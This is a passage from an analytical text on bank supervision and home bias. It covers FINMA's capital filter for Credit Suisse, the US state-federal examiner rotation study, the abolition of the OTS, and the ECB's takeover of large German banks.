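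Unlike Denmark, which had little at stake in the money passing through Danske's Estonian branch, Switzerland had a great deal at stake in Credit Suisse. Yet the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) gave Credit Suisse a concession that made the bank's parent company look about twice as well capitalised as it was. FINMA granted the concession in a formal ruling in 2017 and made the bank disclose the effect every quarter. The dispute is over why FINMA agreed to it and how much it mattered.

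Two accounts draw on the internal record. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee, with members from both chambers of parliament, held 79 hearings and read files from the authorities and the bank for its *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) has more detail on the capital rules but is less critical of FINMA, because it is the supervisor's own review.

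### Two runs on the bank

Between 2012 and 2022 Credit Suisse lost CHF 32.3 billion and paid almost as much, CHF 31.7 billion, in bonuses. Fines, settlements and damages cost it at least another CHF 11 billion. It got into trouble over loans in Mozambique and spying on its own employees, and in 2021 it was caught up in the collapse of two clients, Greensill and Archegos. From 2011 on it raised new capital from investors six times, more than CHF 20 billion in all, partly to cover its losses.

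In early October 2022 a journalist's tweet about an unnamed large bank set off rumours, and clients withdrew CHF 138 billion by the end of the year. Foreign clients left fastest. By FINMA's figures, Credit Suisse lost 81 per cent of its deposits in the Americas that quarter, against 24 per cent in Switzerland. A second run began on 15 March 2023, just after several American regional banks failed, when the chairman of Saudi National Bank, a large shareholder, said his bank would invest no more. This time Swiss households and companies joined in.

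The authorities spent the next four days bargaining, mostly with UBS. Credit Suisse's chairman learned only on Saturday evening that UBS was offering CHF 1 billion, and his bank called the terms unacceptable. On Sunday officials told him that the alternative was liquidation. They also raised the state's guarantees so that UBS would pay more.

The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's figures for public support break down as follows:

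| CHF billion | Made available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank loans under existing rules | 48 | 48 |
| Extra central bank loans under emergency law | 100 | 50 |
| Central bank loans guaranteed by the state | 100 | 70 |
| State guarantee for UBS's losses on Credit Suisse assets | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 257 | 168 |

UBS gave up both state guarantees in August 2023. Taxpayers lost nothing, and the federal government collected CHF 193 million in fees, but nobody could have counted on that outcome in March.

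### How the regulatory filter worked

Credit Suisse's parent bank managed the group's cash and owned its subsidiaries, including large ones in the United States and Britain. FINMA set capital requirements for the whole group and for the parent alone. Capital here means the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The capital ratio is capital divided by the bank's assets, with each asset weighted by its risk.

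A parent bank can buy a subsidiary partly with borrowed money, but if the subsidiary loses value, the whole loss comes out of the parent's capital. Swiss rules of 2013 therefore made a parent deduct its subsidiaries' value from its capital, but required FINMA to soften the deduction if it would raise the capital requirement for the whole group. The large banks had warned parliament that the rules would otherwise go too far. FINMA had always been critical of this exception, and in 2017 it replaced both the deduction and the exception with risk weights on subsidiaries, which would rise in steps over ten years.

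The same ruling contained what FINMA calls the regulatory filter. Swiss accounting rules had allowed a parent to value its subsidiaries as one portfolio, so that a gain on one could offset a loss on another. From January 2020 at the latest, the parent would have to value each one separately. FINMA let Credit Suisse keep using the portfolio method to calculate its capital, though its accounts had to follow the new rule.

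This simplified example uses invented figures. A parent bank has capital of 30 and risk-weighted assets of 300, so its capital ratio is 10 per cent. It owns two subsidiaries, and the accounting rules value them at what they cost or what they would sell for, whichever is lower.

| | Cost | Market value | Value allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary A, on its own | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Subsidiary B, on its own | 20 | 35 | 20 |
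| Sum of the separate values | | | 45 |
| A and B as one portfolio | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Valued as a portfolio, the subsidiaries are worth what they cost, and the parent has nothing to write down. Valued separately, A has lost 15, and the parent may not count B's gain. Its capital falls to 15 and its ratio to 5 per cent. The filter adds the 15 back for the supervisor's purposes. (In practice a write-down also shrinks the risk-weighted assets a little, which the example ignores.)

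Now suppose B's market value drops to 25. The portfolio is then worth only 50, so even with the filter the parent must write off 10, and its ratio falls from 10 to 6.7 per cent. Under separate valuation the ratio does not change, because B is still worth more than it cost and the parent has already booked the loss on A. The filter postpones a loss until the healthier subsidiaries can no longer cover it, which is likely to be when the whole group is in trouble. FINMA accepts that the treatment of subsidiaries it introduced in 2017 worsened the crisis in this way.

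Credit Suisse had several subsidiaries like A. It had paid far more for its American and British businesses than they would later sell for, partly because of purchases such as the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette in 2000.

### What the filter hid

In 2017 FINMA expected the filter to be worth about CHF 8 billion. It was worth CHF 15.3 billion when Credit Suisse first applied it at the end of 2019, and it stayed near that level until 2022 while the rest of the parent's capital shrank. The parent reported a capital ratio of 9.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2022, and the requirement at the end of that year was 9.4 per cent. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee found that the ratio would have been 5 per cent without the filter.

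FINMA had an audit firm check the valuations behind these figures. The firm found that the bank had substantially overestimated the value of its subsidiaries at the end of 2019 and again in mid-2021. FINMA then cut the values it would accept, but according to the committee, this reduced the filter only indirectly.

FINMA says investors knew about the filter from the quarterly reports. The committee replies that the parent bank presented the amount in a way outsiders could hardly understand. Both may be right, since a specialist could have worked out the lower ratio, but most depositors and journalists would not have tried.

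FINMA told the committee that it granted the filter in exchange for a stricter regime. It said Credit Suisse would accept the end of the old relief only in return for the filter, and the government would repeal the old relief only if the bank agreed. The committee found no evidence of such a bargain. Still, FINMA's account is more plausible than it sounds, because the law obliged FINMA to grant the old relief and FINMA could not repeal that law itself. FINMA also wanted to support the bank's restructuring. The Swiss National Bank, the central bank, had reservations when FINMA consulted it.

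It is uncertain how much the filter contributed to the collapse. It changed only the parent's ratio. The group's ratio was 14.1 per cent at the end of 2022, well above its requirement, and clients left because they had lost confidence in the bank. But the parent's weakness limited what managers could do. Selling or shrinking the investment bank meant writing the subsidiaries down to what they were really worth, which the parent could not afford. The committee thinks that without the filter Credit Suisse would have had to raise capital earlier, when investors were more willing to provide it. That seems right for 2020 or 2021, but by autumn 2022 publishing a ratio of 5 per cent could easily have started a run.

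### A long file and few orders

Apart from its handling of the filter, FINMA supervised Credit Suisse actively. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 inspections at the bank and listed 382 points for it to fix, 113 of them high-risk or critical. About 40 of the roughly 112 posts in FINMA's banking division dealt with Credit Suisse and UBS. During the Covid-19 pandemic FINMA stopped Credit Suisse buying back its own shares. It also required the bank to hold one and a half times the standard amount of cash and easily sold assets. By September 2022 Credit Suisse held about CHF 100 billion more of these assets than the general rules required, which was largely why it survived the October run.

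FINMA also opened enforcement proceedings, the formal cases it brings when it suspects a breach of the law. Since 2012 it had completed 11 against the bank and three against individuals. The committee counts eight against members of the executive board because it includes five that were still open.

None of this changed the bank much. According to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee, FINMA mostly put its demands in letters, repeated some of them for years, and very rarely issued a formal ruling, which would have been easier to enforce. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that FINMA had given Credit Suisse full marks for its resolution planning only months before the rescue.

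FINMA's defence is that it used its legal powers in full. It could not fine banks or routinely publish its proceedings. It also had no senior managers regime, under which each top manager is responsible for a defined area and the supervisor can penalise that person for failures there. In a legal commentary for cdbf.ch, *FINMA's admission of helplessness*, Fabien Liégeois read the review as an admission of how little the authority could do.

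FINMA's lack of power to impose fines is probably the weakest part of this defence. Credit Suisse had already paid other authorities and claimants more than CHF 11 billion without reforming, and shareholders bore the cost while managers kept their bonuses. Personal liability might have worked better. The committee found it incomprehensible that nobody could be held responsible for causing so many breaches. But existing law already allowed FINMA to turn its letters into rulings and to refuse the filter.

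### Competitiveness and the government

Until about 2015 Switzerland had some of the strictest rules in the world for banks that are too big to fail, meaning banks that a state cannot let collapse. It had adopted them after it had to rescue UBS in 2008. The political mood then changed, and the government no longer wanted to apply international standards before other financial centres did, because it feared this would put its large banks at a disadvantage. It made concessions to them against the advice of FINMA and the central bank.

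The most damaging delay was in creating a state guarantee for central bank loans to a failing bank. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, recommended something similar in 2016, and FINMA and the central bank wanted it in place by 2018. The Swiss government didn't settle the outlines until spring 2022, so it had to create the guarantee by emergency decree during the second run.

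FINMA came under growing political pressure. Relations between its chair and the finance minister, Ueli Maurer, deteriorated until the chair resigned mid-term at the end of 2020. The government then appointed a successor Maurer had proposed. As with BaFin and its ministry, the pressure is easier to document than its effect. The committee does not say that it made FINMA go easier on Credit Suisse, and FINMA was about to become stricter.

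Officials also reassured the public about the bank while doubting it themselves, much as Iceland's central bank had done in 2008. At the end of November 2022, members of the committee that coordinates the finance ministry, FINMA and the central bank thought a turnaround unlikely. In December, Maurer and the central bank's chairman publicly supported Credit Suisse's new strategy. Maurer was no more candid with his successor, Karin Keller-Sutter, telling her that the bank's situation was stable.

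### How the inquiry divided the blame

The committee held the bank's own leadership responsible for the collapse. It said in its press release that the board and executives had "defied numerous interventions by FINMA", and that it had not found that misconduct by the authorities caused the crisis (Parliamentary Investigation Committee, 2024). Its criticism of FINMA was narrower and focused on the filter, which it considered lawful but "inappropriate" because FINMA had stretched the legal basis, designed the measure badly and misjudged its effect. The committee also could not see why FINMA had abolished one form of relief and brought back another in the same ruling. It blamed the government for the delayed guarantee and for keeping ministers poorly informed in late 2022.

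FINMA (2024) replied that it understood the criticism of how it had implemented the filter. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, welcomed the committee's view that the takeover had been better than the alternatives.

### The charge of favouritism

FINMA was the best informed of the supervisors in the four cases. Nobody deceived it with forged bank statements, as Wirecard deceived its auditors, and from the end of 2019 it could see that the filter was almost twice as large as planned. FINMA had weak powers over managers, but it gave way on capital, where its powers were strong.

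The filter was a favour to Credit Suisse, because FINMA tailored it to the bank's structure and plans. It was not forbearance towards a company already in trouble, since FINMA granted the relief two years before it took effect. The motive is harder to establish. FINMA's strictness on liquidity does not fit the idea of a captured supervisor, and in autumn 2022 it refused most of the further relief that Credit Suisse requested. It allowed some relief when being strict might have caused the bank to fail. If a supervisor lets a bank stay weak in good years, it may have no safe way to be strict with it later.

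Comparing FINMA with more distant authorities only modestly supports the idea of home bias. American and British supervisors had raised their own requirements for Credit Suisse's local subsidiaries, which made it harder for the parent to bring capital home, and in late 2022 FINMA had to persuade foreign supervisors to let the bank fall below some of their liquidity expectations. The foreign supervisors were stricter, but they had their own creditors to protect. FINMA points out that other countries also ease the rules for parent banks. The clearest objection to the filter came from Switzerland's own central bank, just as the Bundesbank had opposed BaFin's ban on short selling. An authority that does not supervise the company day to day may find it easier to say no, even if it is in the same country.

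Credit Suisse's failure would have hurt Switzerland at least as much as other countries. Foreign authorities expected a serious financial crisis if Switzerland liquidated the bank, but foreign depositors had been quicker to leave, foreign supervisors had kept capital in the subsidiaries they oversaw, and the Swiss state and central bank had to supply the rescue money. A supervisor weighing only Swiss interests should therefore have been strict, so the case counts against the view that home supervisors are lenient only when others bear the losses. Swiss politicians seem to have worried more about the visible cost of stricter rules to their banks than about a collapse, which the government had downgraded in its 2017 risk report to a once-in-10-to-50-years event.

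### The dispute over UBS's capital

The takeover left Switzerland with a single global bank, larger than either of the old ones. UBS had asked for lasting relief from capital and liquidity rules as a condition of the deal. The authorities considered this and several other demands particularly problematic. Keller-Sutter, as finance minister, has since pushed for stricter capital requirements. In June 2026, according to Swissinfo's *UBS* (2026), she was still insisting that UBS's parent bank fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital.

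Her proposal addresses the weakness that the filter had hidden. Suppose a foreign subsidiary is worth 10, and its parent has financed it with 6 of capital and 4 of debt. If the subsidiary loses 8, the loss uses up the 6 and another 2 of the capital that the parent needs for its other risks. Full backing would prevent this. A 90 per cent requirement would leave a gap only if the subsidiary lost more than 9.

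UBS resisted the requirement. Shortly before the first parliamentary vote, its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, said it would be "bearable" to meet part of it with AT1 bonds, which a bank can write off in a crisis and which cost it less than shareholders' money (Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote*, 2026). On 23 September 2026 the Council of States, the upper chamber, voted 29 to 16 for 90 per cent in the strictest kind of capital (trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). That was less than the government wanted, but UBS puts the cost at about $16 billion.

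The arguments against the rule resemble those of the years after 2015. Bilanz credited the chamber with defying the bank's lobbying but thought it had put the country's competitiveness at risk (*Diese Folgen hat der UBS-Entscheid für die Schweiz*, 2026). In October two leading Zurich politicians, Carmen Walker Späh and Filippo Leutenegger, campaigned for what they considered proportionate rules (*Prominent Zurich Liberals Lobby Against Too Stringent UBS Capital Requirements*, 2026). In *'Switzerland has spoken'. Will UBS leave?*, Foy (2026) says the bank's options range from retaining billions more in capital to shrinking its business abroad.

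FINMA's request for wider powers has received more support. The government leaned toward granting them in an April 2024 report, and the inquiry committee recommended new powers that December. These powers would close a real gap, but they would not require FINMA to issue rulings more often, and a future government could still press it to be lenient.

The vote in the upper chamber is evidence against a simple theory of national champions, because legislators who had just dealt with the consequences of one big bank's weakness were prepared to impose a heavy cost on the only one left. Parliament may still back down. On 24 November 2026 the economic committee of the National Council, the lower chamber, also backed 90 per cent, but only by 13 votes to 12 (Colliander, *Bakslag för UBS*, 2026). The bankers' association appealed to the full chamber the same day, warning of damage well beyond UBS (*Swiss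 Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council*, 2026).

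## American banks examined by more than one supervisor

There is no way to know whether a more distant supervisor, such as a French one for Wirecard or a Finnish one for Landsbanki, would have been stricter. Danske's Estonian branch comes closest to a test of this because two authorities watched it, but they had different duties, and it was only one branch.

Thousands of small American banks have two supervisors, one from their own state and one from the federal government, which take turns examining them under the same rules. Economists can therefore measure whether the state supervisor is more lenient and, to some extent, find out why.

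### A schedule that banks cannot choose

An American bank can get its licence, called a charter, from the federal government or from a state. A federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises federally chartered banks, which are called national banks. A state-chartered bank has one state supervisor, the state's banking department, and one federal supervisor. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve (the Fed) if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits across the country.

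Simply comparing the ratings of state and national banks would prove little, because banks choose their supervisors. For example, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings banks, after the OCC began to look harder at its property appraisals and the Fed criticised a risky type of mortgage.

In the Riegle Act of 1994, Congress set out to spare banks from having both a state and a federal examination in the same year. State and federal examiners have since taken turns, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Banks do not choose whose turn it is, and the turn does not depend on their condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this schedule to compare the ratings that each bank receives from the two supervisors. Over many banks and years, both supervisors should see banks in similar condition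 on average, so if one still gives worse ratings, the difference comes from the supervisors.

The study covers 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Each examination ended in a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A rating of 3 or worse signals at least moderate concern, and a poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium or block a merger. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination take part in the rotation, so these banks had recently looked healthy. They were also small, and the average bank shared with the FDIC had assets of $95 million in 1996.

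### Federal examiners were stricter

Federal examiners gave the same bank a rating 0.095 worse on average, about a tenth of a grade. That sounds trivial, but ratings seldom change, and it equals about a third of the usual variation in a bank's rating over time. The changes of rating show the pattern more plainly:

| | By federal examiners | By state examiners | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrades of banks shared with the Fed | 476 | 179 | 73% |
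| Downgrades of banks shared with the FDIC | 3,189 | 2,102 | 60% |
| All downgrades | 3,665 | 2,281 | 62% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 | 844 | 69% |
| All upgrades | 1,332 | 1,619 | 45% |

Agarwal and colleagues write that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, though the counts give a ratio of 1.6 overall and more than 2 for serious downgrades. The gap was widest for management, the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgement. State examiners also raised ratings more often, so a typical bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after the next state visit.

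Banks also changed their behaviour under federal supervision. They reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, though their lending did not grow more slowly. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before the federal examiners arrived, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

To find out which supervisor was right, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their bailout money from the 2008 crisis, and where the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at steeper discounts. Individual banks whose past gap was one standard deviation larger were also 40 per cent more likely to become "problem banks", meaning those rated 4 or 5.

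This fits the idea that lenient states delayed action their banks needed, but it is weaker evidence than the ratings themselves. No schedule determined which states had lenient supervisors, and a local recession could have caused both bank failures and lenient ratings. Whether a bank counts as a problem bank also depends partly on how strict its examiner is. Actual failures don't have that problem, but their link with the gap disappears once the calculation also includes problem banks. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove cause and effect here.

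Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors both examined each bank every cycle. Once federal examiners came half as often, the banks' ratings improved by 0.08 relative to similar national and savings banks, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. Supervision evidently became more lenient. State examiners also raised ratings that federal examiners had just lowered, which they would have had little reason to do if the rotation were a sensible way to save resources, with a light check one year and a thorough one the next.

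### From capture to local jobs

The four economists changed their explanation for the gap. Their first draft, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012), tentatively blamed regulatory capture. Most state banking departments depend on fees from the banks they examine, charged in proportion to the banks' assets, while the Fed and the FDIC charge these banks nothing for examinations. A department that angers a large bank may lose the bank and its fees to another supervisor. State examiners were indeed especially lenient with large banks. They were also more lenient in states with more examiners per bank and more experienced examiners, which might mean that they had grown close to the banks or hoped to work for them.

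By 2013, the economists had revised their analysis, and the results no longer supported part of this evidence. States with more experienced examiners were less lenient, and the number of examiners per bank made no difference. Large banks still did better with state examiners, but the economists now noted that large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand.

Concern for the local economy explained the largest part of the gap between federal and state ratings. The gap grew by about half when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and by about a fifth when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. A poor rating can lead to a bank's closure or its sale to an out-of-state rival, and either may reduce jobs and lending in the state. Resources also mattered, though less. States that spent more of their budget on training examiners were somewhat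 stricter, but the size of the budget relative to the banks' assets had no effect.

To test for a revolving door between supervisors and banks, the economists collected former examiners' CVs from a networking website and counted how many in each state had later found jobs in finance. The states with the most departures were stricter, not more lenient as they should have been if examiners were going easy on banks to get jobs, perhaps because banks hire able examiners. States where more officials had been convicted of corruption, or that ranked badly for integrity, were not more lenient either. Agarwal and colleagues published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014. *Bank Supervision*, a survey of the research by Hirtle and Kovner (2020), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that this version still attributes the gap to local economic conditions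 and finds no sign that examiners were serving their own interests.

These tests are evidence against capture as a general explanation, but they could easily miss it at a particular bank, because a state average would not show that one examiner was lenient toward a future employer. The economists had no data on the fees that states actually charged. High public spending per head, one of their rough indicators of a corruption-prone state, was associated with leniency about as closely as unemployment was, though they doubted that this association was a sign of capture.

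A state supervisor who treats a bank leniently to protect local jobs shows home bias. If the bank did nothing to bring this about, the supervisor has not been captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors sent the economists a long letter about their first draft (CSBS 2012). Its president, John Ryan, called the suggestion of capture insulting and said the economists had no evidence for it. They later largely conceded this point. One of them, Amit Seru, had already admitted to a reporter that they could not prove that states went easy on banks to protect their budgets (*Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, 2012).

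CSBS also argued that the economists did not understand how examinations work. State and federal examiners share their findings, often visit banks together and, in joint examinations, decide on the rating together. Esther George, the president of the Kansas City Fed, similarly said that the difference was in who signs the report. Examiners may well cooperate this closely, but that cannot explain the gap, because cooperation should make the two sets of ratings more alike. Their independent judgements may differ by more than the tenth of a grade seen in the ratings. In the 2013 version, leaving out the larger FDIC banks, which have joint examinations, did not change the results.

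California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, objected that a bank's condition can change in the 12 or 18 months between two examinations. Seru answered that over 15 years such changes should not keep favouring one side.

Ryan had a stronger argument when he said that the harsher rating is not necessarily the correct one. Examiners have to use judgement, and a local examiner may know that a region is doing better than the country as a whole. The rotation measures only the difference between the two supervisors, so it cannot show which one is right. The later trouble at leniently rated banks is evidence against the states, but for the reasons above it is not conclusive.

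Haraf suspected bias because two of the four economists worked at Federal Reserve banks. Seru said the Fed had not influanced anything they wrote. But the ratings are confidential, and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors said it lacked the access it needed to challenge the calculations.

### The end of the Office of Thrift Supervision

As a federal agency like the OCC, the OTS had no state economy to protect. Granja and Leuz tested its reputation for laxity by tracking its banks under their new supervisors after Congress abolished the agency.

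On 21 July 2011, the OCC took over supervision of 649 federally chartered savings banks from the OTS, and the FDIC took over 59 state-chartered ones, regardless of the banks' condition. Granja and Leuz compared these savings banks, before and after that date, with commercial banks whose supervisors had not changed. If the OTS had let its banks hide losses, those losses should have come to light soon after the change.

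The share of loans classed as nonperforming at the former OTS banks rose by 0.37 percentage points relative to the other banks. Write-offs and the money set aside for losses rose by smaller amounts. These were increases of 20 to 30 per cent over the usual levels. The new supervisors also took formal action more often and asked for more when they did, including better information about borrowers and checks on whether senior managers were qualified. More directors and executives left the banks.

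The increases appeared both where house prices had fallen a lot and where they had fallen little, so the housing crash alone probably doesn't explain them, even though savings banks had lent mostly for housing. The increases were also larger where the OTS's regional offices had seemed more lenient.

Under stricter supervision, the former OTS banks increased their lending to small businesses by about 10 per cent compared with other banks in the same county and year, without more loans going bad. Granja and Leuz attribute this to better management, since the increase was concentrated in banks that had replaced directors or adopted formal models of credit risk. However, banks with below-average capital cut their lending. By 2011 most savings banks had come through the crisis with enough capital, so the same strictness might have done more harm in 2009.

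Like the state departments, the OTS was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, so it gained when a lender like Countrywide arrived and stood to lose if a large one left. This seems to have given it a motive for leniency, but the OCC is funded the same way and was stricter. The OTS may have been more vulnerable because it depended on a single type of bank, which made up about a tenth of the country's deposit-taking institutions, but this is a plausible guess.

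Personal ties between examiners and bankers are a less likely explanation for the leniency. On the day of the change, 674 OTS employees moved to the OCC, which trained them in its own procedures. If many of them went on examining banks, but more strictly, the leniency probably came more from OTS policies than from friendships.

### Lobbying and the revolving door

The rotation and the end of the OTS show how lenient supervisors were, but not whether banks tried to influence them. Lambert (2018), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, compared American banks that lobbied during the financial crisis and its aftermath with banks that did not. He estimates that lobbying reduced a bank's chance of a severe enforcement action by 44.7 per cent, and that each further year of lobbying experience reduced it by 11.4 per cent. The effect was strongest for national banks that lobbied the OCC,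 which had been stricter than the OTS.

Lambert concludes that capture fits the evidence better than the innocent explanation, which is that banks lobby to show their supervisors they are sounder than they look. He cannot rule that explanation out entirely, but if it were right, lobbying banks should have done better than others afterwards, and they did worse. Their risk of default was 12 per cent higher, and their return on assets was almost 50 per cent lower. They had also expanded faster before the crisis and had more bad loans after it.

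The lobbying comparison is the best evidence of capture in any of these studies. Banks choose whether to lobby but not when their supervisors rotate, so this comparison lacks the main strength of the rotation. But the most obvious source of error would make lobbying's effect look too small, because troubled banks have more reason to lobby and are also more likely to face enforcement.

The evidence on careers is more reassuring. An older view, which Hirtle and Kovner trace to the economist Edward Kane, is that supervisors put off dealing with weak banks because they expected to have moved to another job, probably in the private sector, before the problems became public. Kane thought this had contributed to the American savings bank crisis of the 1980s. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who also co-wrote the rotation study, later tracked supervisors' moves into and out of private jobs. If officials were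 earning those jobs through leniency, one would expect them to leave mostly when enforcement was light, but moves in both directions were most common when it was heavy. They think that banks and supervisors were learning from each other, and that stricter enforcement led banks to hire people who understood the rules.

Hirtle and Kovner call the evidence on career incentives mixed and think capture may not play a large role in the United States or Europe. Their survey is careful, but they work for a supervisor. They also point out that much of the relevant information is available only to researchers inside the supervisory agencies, so the people best placed to find capture mostly work for the agencies it would embarrass.

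### From states to nations

A state supervisor's position towards the rest of the country is much like a home supervisor's towards the rest of the world. When a state-chartered bank fails, an insurance fund financed by banks across the country covers its insured depositors, while many of the lost jobs and loans are local. In the terms used earlier, *h*, the local share of the losses from waiting, is small, and *C*, the local cost of acting, is large. *C* also rises in a recession, when the gap between state and federal ratings widened. The rotation study is therefore good evidence that ordinary officials give extra weight to costs at home, even without bribes or promises of jobs.

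Distance alone does not make a supervisor strict. Hirtle and Kovner describe several studies in which a supervisor closed a regional office and handed its banks to staff further away. Those banks generally took more risk and earned less. The supervisor's motives had presumably stayed the same, but it now knew less about the banks or paid them less attention. In the rotation, by contrast, both supervisors sent examiners to the bank, but the federal ones had less at stake in the local economy.

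The rotation is weaker evidence about national champions, since a bank with assets of $95 million is not one. State examiners were about 30 per cent more lenient, relative to federal ones, with banks one standard deviation larger. This suggests that favour grows with a bank's local importance, but applying the finding to a bank the size of Credit Suisse is a large extrapolation. A state examiner also knows that a federal one will normally look at the same bank within 18 months, and few national supervisors face a similar check. Agarwal and colleagues recommended one for Europe, with tripwires that would let a more distant authority step in, especially in hard times and at large banks.

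The federal government is the home supervisor of the largest American banks, and it may not be as strict with them as it is with small state banks. According to CSBS, the largest banks that taxpayers rescued in 2008 never faced a formal enforcement action, and supervisors never classed any of them as a problem bank. CSBS had an interest in shifting the blame, but it quoted the minutes of an FDIC board meeting on 23 November 2008 about emergency help for Citigroup. The bank's liquidity rating was then a 3, the middle of the scale. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, asked how that could be when the OCC was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks for lack of funding. John Dugan, head of the OCC, replied that the rating essentially anticipated the rescue the board was about to approve. Bair answered that the FDIC did not rate liquidity that way, and that other banks did not get such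 treatment.

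## Large euro-area banks before and after the European Central Bank took over

The banks in the American rotation study were mostly too small to be national champions, so the euro area offers a closer test. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the largest banks, while national supervisors kept the rest. Many companies borrow from both a large bank and a small one. If national supervisors had been letting large banks understate the risk of these borrowers, the understatement should have shrunk after the change. Haselmann, Singla and Vig tested this with German loan records in *Supranational Supervision* (2022).

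### What moved in November 2014

Euro-area leaders agreed on the transfer in June 2012, after a financial crisis in which national authorities had dealt with failing banks without coordinating. On 4 November 2014 the ECB became the direct supervisor of roughly 130 banks, which held about 85 per cent of the area's banking assets. It took on banks with assets of more than €30 billion or more than a fifth of their home country's GDP, each country's three largest banks, banks that had sought European rescue money, and some with large cross-border business. The others stayed with their national supervisors, under the same capital rules. According to Eurofi's *Diversity of the EU banking sector* (2026), the ECB now supervises 112 banking groups, which include 823 of the euro area's roughly 3,000 credit institutions.

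The ECB shares this work with national supervisors. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff, supervisors from the bank's home country and supervisors from any other euro-area country where the bank does substantial business. The team's head cannot come from the home country. National authorities also have seats on the ECB's Supervisory Board, which sets capital requirements and penalties. The home supervisor therefore still takes part in decisions and does much of the daily work, but can no longer decide by itself.

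### One borrower at two banks

A bank's capital requirement depends on the risk weights of its loans, the percentages at which they count towards the requirement. Large banks usually calculate these weights with their own models. The most important input is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to pay within the next year. Supervisors approve the models, review them every year and can demand more cautious estimates. A supervisor can therefore do a bank a considerable favour by accepting an optimistic model, which lowers its capital requirement in a way outsiders would hardly notice.

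Haselmann and colleagues studied all 43 German banks that used their own models. The ECB took over supervision of 29 of them, with average assets of €205 billion. BaFin and the Bundesbank kept supervising the other 14, which averaged €24 billion. The study uses data from 2008 to 2017 from Germany's credit register, which records what each bank reports every quarter about each corporate borrower.

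Suppose a machine maker borrows from one bank in each group. If its orders collapse, both banks should report a higher risk, so bad news about the company cannot explain a gap between them. A permanent difference between the loans, such as better collateral at one bank, cannot explain a change in the gap. If the large bank's risk weight rises relative to the small bank's just after the ECB takes over, the most likely reason is the change of supervisor.

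The gaps between the two groups of banks, for loans to the same companies, were as follows:

| Large banks compared with small ones | 2012–2014, all under national supervision | 2015–2017, large banks under the ECB |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 8.2 percentage points lower | No clear difference |
| Estimated probability of default | 2.2% lower | No clear difference |
| Loss rate on the loans | 0.6 percentage points (60 basis points) higher | No clear difference |

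A €100 million loan illustrates the first column. If the small bank gives the loan a risk weight of 50 per cent, that bank needs €5.25 million of capital (100 × 0.50 × 0.105) at the 10.5 per cent capital ratio that Haselmann and colleagues cite. The large bank would use a weight of 41.8 per cent and need €4.39 million, about €0.86 million less, even though it can expect to lose €0.6 million more on the loan.

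The losses make the lower weights suspicious. Better collateral could justify giving a large bank a lower weight than a small one, but then the large bank should have lost less when borrowers failed. The true gap may have been even wider, because banks have reasons to delay admitting losses.

The evidence from default estimates is weaker. These are the easiest estimates to compare, since a company's chance of failing does not depend on which bank estimates it, and they differed by only 2.2 per cent. Even if risk weights moved in full proportion to them, that would explain only about one point of the 8.2-point gap. Haselmann and colleagues suspect that large banks understated other inputs, such as how much they would lose after a default. Large banks more often use the advanced version of the method, which lets them estimate those inputs themselves. Some of the gap may therefore come from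 the choice of method, which the rules allowed, and not from supervisors' leniency towards a particular model.

In the strictest version of the comparison, the large banks' risk weights rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to the small banks' after the ECB took over. Their average weight had been about 47 per cent, so this meant roughly 15 per cent more capital against the same loans. Most of the change came from the large banks, whose average weight rose by 5.7 points while the small banks' fell by 1.2. The large banks' default estimates also rose, by 4.1 per cent relative to the small banks'.

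Riskier lending does not explain the increase in risk weights. On loans that ran through the whole period, the large banks' loss rates did not change relative to the small banks'. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the gap in losses disappears after 2014. Haselmann and colleagues suggest that large banks also adjusted the terms of their loans. But neither unchanged nor lower relative losses would explain higher risk weights.

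Something else could have affected large banks around 2014, so Haselmann and colleagues repeated the comparison using only banks with assets below €50 billion. Those under the ECB still raised their weights by 4.1 points more than the others. They also split the banks that stayed with the national supervisor at an arbitrary line of €15 billion and found no such difference between the larger and smaller ones. Leaving out Germany's seven largest banks lowered the main estimate only to 6 points, so the result did not depend on Deutsche Bank and a few other giants.

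### Teams with fewer home supervisors

A stricter ECB might simply have been a better-equipped supervisor. The make-up of the joint teams gives some indication of whether nationality mattered too.

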